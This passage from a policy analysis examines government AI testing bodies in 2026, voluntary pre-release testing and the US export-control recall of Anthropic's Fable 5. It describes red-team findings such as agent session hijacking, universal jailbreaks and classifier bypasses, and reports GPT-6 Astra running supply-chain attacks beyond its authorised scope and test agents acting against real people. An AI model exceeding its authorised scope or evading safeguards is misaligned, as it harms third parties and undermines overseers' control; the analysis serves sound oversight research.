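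AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking is correct can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, so testers need a record of every step. AISI sees only as much of that record as each company allows, whereas the AI Office can demand it.

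Testers have little time. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks American labs to voluntarily submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before they give them to other partners. If AISI had the full 30 days and put 100 technical staff on one model, they could do about 2,100 person-days of work. If half of them stayed on research and three labs submitted models in the same month, each model would get about 350 person-days. Some work can't go faster with more people. For example, a tester who breaks a safeguard has to wait for the lab to repair it before trying to break it again.

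The main shortage therefore differs between the bodies. AISI most lacks access and time. Doubling its budget would let it hire more people, but it still couldn't make a lab hand over a model earlier or open its training records. The AI Office has a legal right to access but only about 40 people to use it, so it needs skilled staff more than new powers.

The US center is short of nearly everything, but more money wouldn't be enough, because officials could ignore its reports even if they were better. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's most advanced model days before the government forced the company to take the model offline, and Transformer concludes that the center's evaluations had little influence on what happened.

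Across the three bodies, access, including enough time to use it, is the hardest limit to overcome. A government can pay for more evaluators, but a body that relies on voluntary testing can't make a lab cooperate. The EU's AI Office will be a good test of this view. If it has full legal access and still misses serious flaws that better-staffed testers find, then staffing matters more than access.

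### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

Public testers can reply that they don't need anything like a lab's budget because finding one serious flaw costs far less than training a model, and there is good evidence for this. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from the US center. The center's smaller staff may explain this, although it may also have found flaws that it and the labs kept confidential.

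Showing that a model has no serious flaw is much harder. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in a fraction *p* of attempts. The chance that *n* independent attempts all miss the flaw is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts have about a 95% chance of finding the flaw. At $5 an attempt, including the cost of checking the answer, that search costs $15,000.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million attempts with no failures, because *n* such attempts show only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. At the same price, this would cost $15 million, the US center's entire 2026 funding, including the loan. The test would cover only one kind of misuse in one version of one model. Even if the model passed, it could still fail once a day if it received a million such requests a day.

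This calculation overstates how much the tester can learn, because it assumes that real users make the same kinds of attempts as the tester. A skilled attacker looks for the one phrasing that works, and testing three million ordinary requests reveals little about a request that nobody has thought of yet. The lab may also change the model before the tester has finished.

A small tester can be useful for finding flaws, but its failure to find any is weak evidence that a model is safe. The lab may still present that result to customers as an endorsement. A government could require the lab to produce evidence that its model is safe and have the public body check it. Checking this evidence costs less than producing it, but the public body would need the lab's records, so access would again be a problem.

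### Who controls the US center?

A testing body with enough money and access is still of limited use if it can't report what it finds. In 2026 it became doubtful that the US center could. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become its director. The White House forced him out after four days. Officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

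The center also stopped publishing. In May, White House officials told it to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop releasing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new executive order. The center kept testing in private. Congress began asking about the halt in August, but the center had not resumed publication by November.

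Control of the center had already begun to move towards the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage it, according to a report that CNA relayed in October. The plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House would have them report to the same two men. In November the Associated Press revealed that the center's staff informally reported to a White House office.

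Critics see this line as political control and fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Others think that being closer to the president would bring the center prominence and perhaps funding. A White House official defended the move by pointing to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This argument has some weight, since the center had little say in decisions about Anthropic's models when it was further from the president. A testing body can also be close to a head of government without being silenced. In July 2026 AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the British prime minister's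 AI adviser, and labs were still publishing flaws that AISI had found.

So far, the evidence fits the critics' reading better. The closer relationship hasn't brought the center a larger appropriation, a permanent director or permission to publish. In November the administration also refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It is less clear that the officials who stopped the center from publishing were trying to help the labs. Cairncross wanted security to count for more in testing, while David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow releases.

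Political control can hurt an AI company as easily as help one. The White House removed Burns partly because it distrusted Anthropic. Outsiders might now suspect that an unfavourable finding about Anthropic's models is part of the feud, or that a favourable finding about a rival's is a reward. They can't check either suspicion when the center doesn't publish its methods and results. A law defining the center's duties would make it harder for an administration to sideline it. Obernolte's bill would do this, but it had not passed by July.

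### Could the labs capture their testers?

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees, can happen without bribery. A public tester could drift this way because it needs the labs' cooperation, because its staff share the labs' outlook, or because the labs help to shape its budget and mandate.

A public body that relies on a lab's voluntary cooperation may fear that a harsh report will get it less time with the next model. It might soften the wording or omit a finding without the public knowing. Anthropic and OpenAI are also promoting private evaluation firms, whose access they can limit or end. When a lab can choose among testers, each tester has a reason to please it. The AI Office is less exposed to this pressure because it has legal powers.

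Governments can come to depend on AI companies in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory, for which the Treasury has announced £100 million of public money. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and the credits may be good value. But a government that relies on gifts from two companies has another reason to avoid disputes with them, including disputes over what powers AISI should have.

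Staff who move between labs and public bodies bring knowledge that governments badly need about how labs build models and where flaws are likely to be. AISI's leaders include people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the AI Office hired a safety specialist from Google. These employees may have friends at the labs, and the pay gap gives them a strong reason to go back. Kratsios wants experts to come to the US center for "tours of duty", which implies that many will return to industry. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a lab may avoid angering it, or may try to impress it by finding flaws that its own staff missed.

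Banning former lab employees would exclude many of the best evaluators to guard against a risk that is hard to measure. Burns had already given up his Anthropic equity, which dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the administration still lost a qualified director. Keeping new recruits away from decisions about their former employers would make more sense, although that is difficult in a small office that tests only a few companies.

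Industry has mostly lobbied for larger public testing bodies. OpenAI urged administration officials to preserve the US center's power, and in June 2026 it published a policy plan that called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. Before the October Budget, the British industry group techUK asked for more AISI funding, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) calls the increase a "welcome win".

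This could be a sign of capture, since a voluntary tester benefits labs. It finds flaws at public expense, its work reassures customers, and it can't stop a launch. OpenAI also had reason to prefer a familiar civilian tester to security officials. The executive order gave those officials a larger role, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that labs might worry about them slowing the release of risky models.

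But the money could be useful whatever OpenAI's motives are. If Congress gave the center $100 million, it could hire more people to look for flaws in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI couldn't choose which flaws they found. Public money would also leave the center less dependent on favours from the labs. The conditions attached to the money matter more than who asks for it. An early draft of the Great American AI Act, for example, would authorise $100 million for the center but also override some state AI laws. A lab might support that bill because it wants better testing or fewer state rules.

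## What does voluntary testing before release change?

Voluntary testing has led AI companies to fix safeguards, sometimes within a day. In the cases that companies and testers have documented, it has not visibly led a company to restrict, delay or cancel a release. Part of the reason is that access agreements let testers examine a model but leave every launch decision to the company.

### What an access agreement provides

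Most access agreements are memorandums of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do but are not legally binding. The US center signed its first ones in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to give it access to new models "prior to and following their public release", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). NIST announced at the time that the center also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and by then it had renegotiated the older ones to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

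AISI designs its tests and drafts the outline of its report before the model arrives, as it explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). This saves time and makes it harder for testers to fit their claims to the results afterwards.

The lab then supplies the version it plans to release and, ideally, a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. AISI also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further on test tasks and see the lab's own results. Labs have sometimes gone beyond this list. In 2025, OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning its monitoring models produced when assessing conversations. Anthropic showed government testers the score its filters gave each attempted attack, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close.

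How long testers need depends on how thorough the tests are. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests that include some manual work by experts take one to two weeks, and the most thorough ones, which may compare people working with and without the model, can take several weeks. AISI wanted to reserve the slower tests for models that did worryingly well on the quick ones.

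*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives the dates of one private test. OpenAI gave the biosecurity group SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026, 22 days before its release. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings after four days, received updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November. It therefore had a week with the versions closest to the finished product, and OpenAI had four days to act on the final report before release.

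The lab and some officials receive the findings. In the United States, evaluators from several government agencies can take part in tests and give feedback through a task force that the center runs. AISI limits access among its own staff and uses code names for companies and tests. It doesn't reveal its full methods to labs, and it wants them to promise not to log its questions, since a lab that had the questions could train its model to pass.

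The public learns about a test mainly from the lab's "system card", a document on a model's abilities and safety that comes out at launch. AISI also publishes some results, often later. The US center published assessments until the White House halted them in 2026, so the public now depends largely on the labs to learn what the center finds.

Testers cannot fail a model under these agreements. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for its tests to certify a system as safe. It hoped governments would help define thresholds in advance, along with the actions a lab should take if a model crossed them. Without an agreed threshold, a lab can accept all of a tester's findings and still release the model on schedule.

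CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. This total measures CAISI's activity and includes tests done after release. Individual cases are needed to show whether labs acted on the results.

### The repairs of 2025

The most detailed accounts of repairs come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which each published one on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US center found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. A sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The center's staff first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both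 flaws within one business day.

This repair of a safeguard is a clear case of step 2 on the five-step scale. It is also fairly good evidence of influence, because OpenAI had launched the product without finding the flaws, and finding them took an unusual mix of skills. Although the center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, it made these attacks on the version the public was already using, so the repair isn't evidence for testing before release.

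AISI's work with OpenAI began before launch. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping anyone make biological weapons. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again. The two met roughly weekly and repeated this process through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to fix how it enforced its policies or to train its filters further. OpenAI did not say how many fixes it made or how long each took.

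AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past safeguards for many harmful requests. They also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. The testers had three months of practice by then, so the extra difficulty probably reflects better safeguards. However, this account of AISI's judgement comes from OpenAI.

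Counting the reports overstates how much AISI protected the public. Its testers had inside information and did not risk being banned, so they found some flaws that ordinary attackers would have struggled to find. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, and these might have caught some of the same flaws.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the company's "constitutional classifiers", filters that look for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It lists five examples of what AISI and the US center achieved, including attacks that used hidden instructions and others that disguised harmful requests. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses, but after one attack it redesigned the safeguard's architecture because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks. The redesign is probably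 the most expensive change in either account, although it is still step 2. Anthropic said that testers found some flaws before release and some after, but didn't give the total number of flaws or the repair times.

The two governments endorsed these accounts, but their endorsements add little independent evidence. NIST cited the companies' posts when it said the US center's work had led to concrete security improvements, and AISI referred its readers to the same posts. The labs had an interest in describing the partnership as a success, but OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a flaw that let attackers take over a customer's session, so its most specific claims are credible.

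These repairs don't last indefinitely. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Each repair can make attacks harder, but testers have to test repeatedly, so a lab needs to keep giving them access.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Many of AISI's published results in 2026 concern what models can do, or tend to do, when their safeguards are off. A lab can't fix the problems these results reveal as quickly as it can fix a filter.

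In spring 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulations. In both cases the labs and governments learned something about the models, which is step 1.

Anthropic has given its recent Mythos models only to approved partners. It did this even with Mythos 5.1, which it did not give to AISI, so it evidently has other reasons for these restrictions. The restrictions therefore don't show that AISI should be credited with step 3 as well. If Anthropic repaired any of the vulnerabilities that AISI found in Mythos and Fable, those repairs would count as step 2.

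GPT-6 Astra is a better test of influence because AISI had an unwelcome finding before launch. AISI tested the model in a simulated computer network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside its assignment. The rate was 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

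Unclear instructions may explain part of the 29.2%. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. The model often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. AISI also warned that the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

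OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In its safety overview, OpenAI called Astra better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results can be true, because the tests differed. A customer who saw only OpenAI's figures would have had no reason to suspect that Astra did worse than its predecessor in a test AISI designed.

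OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on AISI's alignment tests. Socket, a software security company, noted that the launch announcement left out the independent findings. There is no public sign that the findings changed the release date, the customers or the product, so this case is step 1. OpenAI could reply that the public version has the filters AISI had switched off, which are designed to block such attacks. AISI accepted this but thought that containment and monitoring might also be necessary, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

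AISI's finding may have influenced a later release decision. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). AISI had found a similar weakness in the previous version. But OpenAI's test models had also reached outside systems in several incidents, which could have led to the same decision. Without the company's internal records, the extent of AISI's influence is unknown.

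On 1 December AISI published another test of OpenAI's models, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Both models broke into a simulated company network in which AISI had planted no weaknesses. AISI had spent five months building and securing the simulation, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders and the models' safeguards were off. The result is step 1, and it points to a practical problem for testers, which is that a model can exhaust a test far faster than they can build a new one.

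SecureBio's test of the same model did lead to a repair. An early variant with one layer of filters disabled rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the repair added a second layer of protection. This case shows that private testers can get labs to make the same kind of change as government testers can.

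### Late and missing tests

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March. Google had given AISI access to the model only after the release. Testing at that point can still lead to a fix, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, but it can't affect the launch. AISI and Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement in December 2025.

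The test of GPT-6 Astra may have been short. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, in the week after the launch, as saying that AISI had tested the model "only last week" and before public release. If the spokesperson meant this literally, AISI was still testing in the last few days before the 3 September launch. Testing that ends so close to launch makes it more expensive for the lab to act on the results.

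AISI has considered testing an earlier version of a model that resembles the finished one. This would give the lab more time to respond, but the two versions could differ in ways that matter. In 2024, AISI didn't yet know how to measure whether they were similar enough.

The table places the cases on the five-step scale. The last column shows the highest step that the public evidence supports.

| Model or safeguard | Tester | Timing | Known result | Step |
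|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | US center | After release | Two flaws fixed within one business day | 2 |
| Biological safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | AISI | Before release and through both launches | More than a dozen reports, several kinds of repair | 2 |
| Anthropic's classifiers | AISI and US center | Before and after release | Patches and one redesign | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AISI | After release | No known change | 1 at most |
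| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI | Results published spring 2026 | New evidence of cyber ability | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Results published spring 2026 | New evidence of cyber ability | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Before release | Finding in system card, no known change to launch | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | None outside the US | | AISI had no access | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Results published two weeks after release | New evidence of cyber ability | 1 |
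| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio (private) | Before release | Stronger refusals | 2 |

Secrecy could partly explain the absence of steps 3 to 5. A lab might postpone a launch by a week to fix something AISI found and never mention it, particularly if it hadn't announced a date. But labs do publicise their fixes, and delaying a launch for safety would also make them look responsible. The simplest explanation is that the problems found so far have mostly been ones labs could fix easily or were willing to accept.

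### Why labs cooperate

One reason companies agree to voluntary testing is that they get useful work for free. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. If a criminal had found it first, OpenAI could have lost customers.

Governments also have knowledge that labs can't get by hiring experts. A company can't easily judge which answers about nuclear weapons are dangerous, because much of the relevant information is classified. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, on a classifier to detect nuclear misuse. Anthropic has since used it on conversations with Claude and says it works well in early data.

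A government test can also reassure customers. When OpenAI offered the US center early access in 2024, Schwartz suggested in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* that an agency's approval would help the company win trust, and that OpenAI wouldn't want a rival to get it first. AISI doesn't certify models, but a customer who sees its name in a system card may not know that.

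Labs may also hope that voluntary testing will spare them stricter rules. In 2024, while California was considering its own AI safety bill, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI has since argued for a single national system in which the federal government leads the testing of the most advanced models. It wants Congress to pass a law, so it doesn't oppose all regulation, but one federal tester would probably suit it better than different demands from many states.

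Cooperation is also risky for a lab that hands over a model without safeguards, because it has to trust the tester to contain the model. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted systems during a cyber test that started on 25 July. Two of the 19 such events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another lab's models. AISI later disclosed that agents in its test had acted against real people and organisations, and it tightened security.

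Some of these reasons weaken more than others as a launch date approaches. A lab that wants to find its own flaws has good reason to give the tester enough time. If it mainly wants the tester's name in its system card, a short test will do, and an unwelcome finding may not do it much harm. AISI's result on GPT-6 Astra appeared in the system card, and the government still cited the test as a success.

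### How AISI lost access in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access, the first time it had excluded AISI from pre-release testing. American testers did have access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the Commons committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

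On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (article carried by Business Standard). On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

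It isn't clear whether the request explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. Press accounts in October said it did, and a senior US official told Politico that the policy had been for the US to review "every new frontier model" first. But AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only two days after Mythos 5.1. Perhaps US agencies had already finished reviewing Astra, or Anthropic was being more careful than OpenAI after its dispute with Washington over foreign access to its models. Anthropic gave no explanation at the time.

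A rule that US agencies test models first can leave AISI with less time, even if the agencies eventually give it access. If a lab makes a model available 30 days before launch, the maximum requested under the June executive order, and US agencies use 20 of those days, AISI has ten left. Ten days is enough for a standard test but not for its most thorough one. The public also learns less, because AISI publishes results and the US center currently doesn't.

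On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* repeated the Telegraph's account. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reported in November that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption could have been longer. If it began with Mythos 5.1, it lasted about 40 days.

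AISI's later work is better evidence that access returned, at least at OpenAI. Its December paper covers GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, which members of the public can't do, so OpenAI must have provided special access after the reported reversal. The paper's abstract doesn't give the test date, so the test could have taken place after the launch.

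The evidence for the other labs is weaker. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that the reversal also covered Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But AISI's posts up to 26 October include no test of an Anthropic model newer than Mythos 5, and its December paper covers only OpenAI's models. AISI plans to try its new cyberattack simulation on other companies' models. To test them under the same conditions, it will need versions without cyber safeguards, which the companies can still refuse to provide.

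## Can Washington delay or withdraw a model without a licensing law?

No American law requires a company to get a licence before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks. It also asked OpenAI to give one of its models only to selected partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. These restrictions and delays are steps 3 and 4 of the scale, which no documented case of voluntary testing has visibly reached.

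### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 had strong filters to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, so Anthropic limited it to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company claimed the government had also approved the release.

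At 5:21pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. That evening it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept running.

The two sides then talked daily. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). NDTV Profit (2026) adds that Tom Brown, a co-founder, reportedly took over the negotiations from the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

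On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned at first only to the approved organisations, all of them American, while Anthropic discussed its other partners with the government.

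### An export rule for an online service

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive technology. It can privately notify a company, through an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Lutnick's letter took effect as soon as it arrived.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation allows extra licence requirements in certain cases, and Lutnick invoked it by citing the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence.

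Export law applies according to a person's nationality as well as their location. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so Anthropic needed a licence to serve a French engineer in Texas as well as one in Paris. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

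Many people also use the models indirectly, through an employer's software that sends requests automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that this could count as a deemed export too. To comply safely with a rule about foreigners that evening, Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well.

Officials may have wanted this result. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that in their first call, officials simply asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. If so, export law let them enforce a recall that no other law clearly allowed.

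Lawyers doubt that export law gives the government this power. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) points out that the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s established that the government can control exports of computer code. But Anthropic's customers never receive the model's code. They send a prompt to a server and get an answer back. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether this counts as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes controlling the mere use of a model as unprecedented. The controls ended after 18 days, which left little time for a court to rule on the question.

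### How serious was the bypass?

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon is a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the flaw.

Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. The officials had also warned Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. They said the company dismissed their concerns and told them that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A senior official called Anthropic's response reckless, and people in three parts of the administration felt that the company could have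 avoided the controls by engaging more seriously.

The source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this. The source said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, that officials gave no details in the first call, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. As Anthropic understood it, the technique mostly involved asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws in it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried could do the exploit task from Amazon's report, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over flaws this narrow, no frontier lab could launch anything.

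Anthropic has better public evidence about the size of the flaw. It named the models and the task in its comparison, while the officials who claimed a much larger bypass spoke anonymously and gave no test results. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work also rejected the word "jailbreak", according to Hoefer. A group of cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse its decision.

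Hoefer mentions a single-source press account that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That fear would fit Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence better than Amazon's report does. Anthropic said nobody had raised the issue with it.

Outsiders can't tell who behaved badly on the phone. Officials had some reason to care about Anthropic's attitude, because a flaw is more dangerous when the company is less willing to fix it. But the officials published no rule on how quickly a company must respond or what happens if it doesn't.

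The two sides may also have disagreed about when a government should restrict a model. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials act only if a model lets an adversary do something that existing tools don't. Under a capability-based approach, they act whenever a model has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence under the incremental-risk approach but irrelevant under the capability-based one.

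Each approach has serious arguments for it. Restricting what everyone can already get burdens American firms and achieves little. But nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. The capability-based approach is also easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do.

Lutnick's choice of targets doesn't fit the capability-based approach well. He left Claude Opus 4.8 on sale, and the government took no such action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic said both models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Either officials believed Fable 5 could do much more than the report showed, or they applied the approach selectively.

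### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got a slightly worse product.

The repair was a filter for one known bypass technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that the model kept the underlying ability and that such a filter does nothing about techniques nobody has found yet. This was a modest remedy if, as officials claimed, the bypass exposed the model's full hacking abilities. If the flaw was minor, as Anthropic claimed, the recall was very expensive for what it fixed.

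The promises Anthropic made to the government may matter more. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with help from its engineers. It will also report serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside computing power for government testing, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Some of this continued earlier work, and no statute enforces the promises, but Anthropic made them to a department that had just shut down its best product.

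Lutnick announced on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. "Approve" suggests that the department had licensing authority, although no licensing law existed.

### The US center's part

BIS did not consult other departments before Lutnick sent the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that their review was not necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal agreement.

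When members of Congress asked Kessler whether Amazon's chief executive had prompted the directive, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks. When they asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said such assessments were the job of another part of the Commerce Department and named the US center. This is the clearest public link between the center and the directive, although Kessler did not say the center had found Fable 5 too dangerous.

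Other evidence suggests that the center had little to do with the shutdown. The flaw came from Amazon. Anthropic also reported that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, their work gave Lutnick little reason to recall the model. The public has only Anthropic's word for the researchers' view, because the White House had stopped the center from publishing its assessments.

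Lutnick would therefore probably have issued the directive even if the center had not existed. The center's main influence on Fable 5 may have been to bring the model back sooner, since officials needed somebody to check Anthropic's new filter and the center's staff tested it before Lutnick lifted the controls.

### A voluntary order and an unpublished framework

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before the launch. An early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final version is voluntary and cuts the period to 30 days. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four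 parts:

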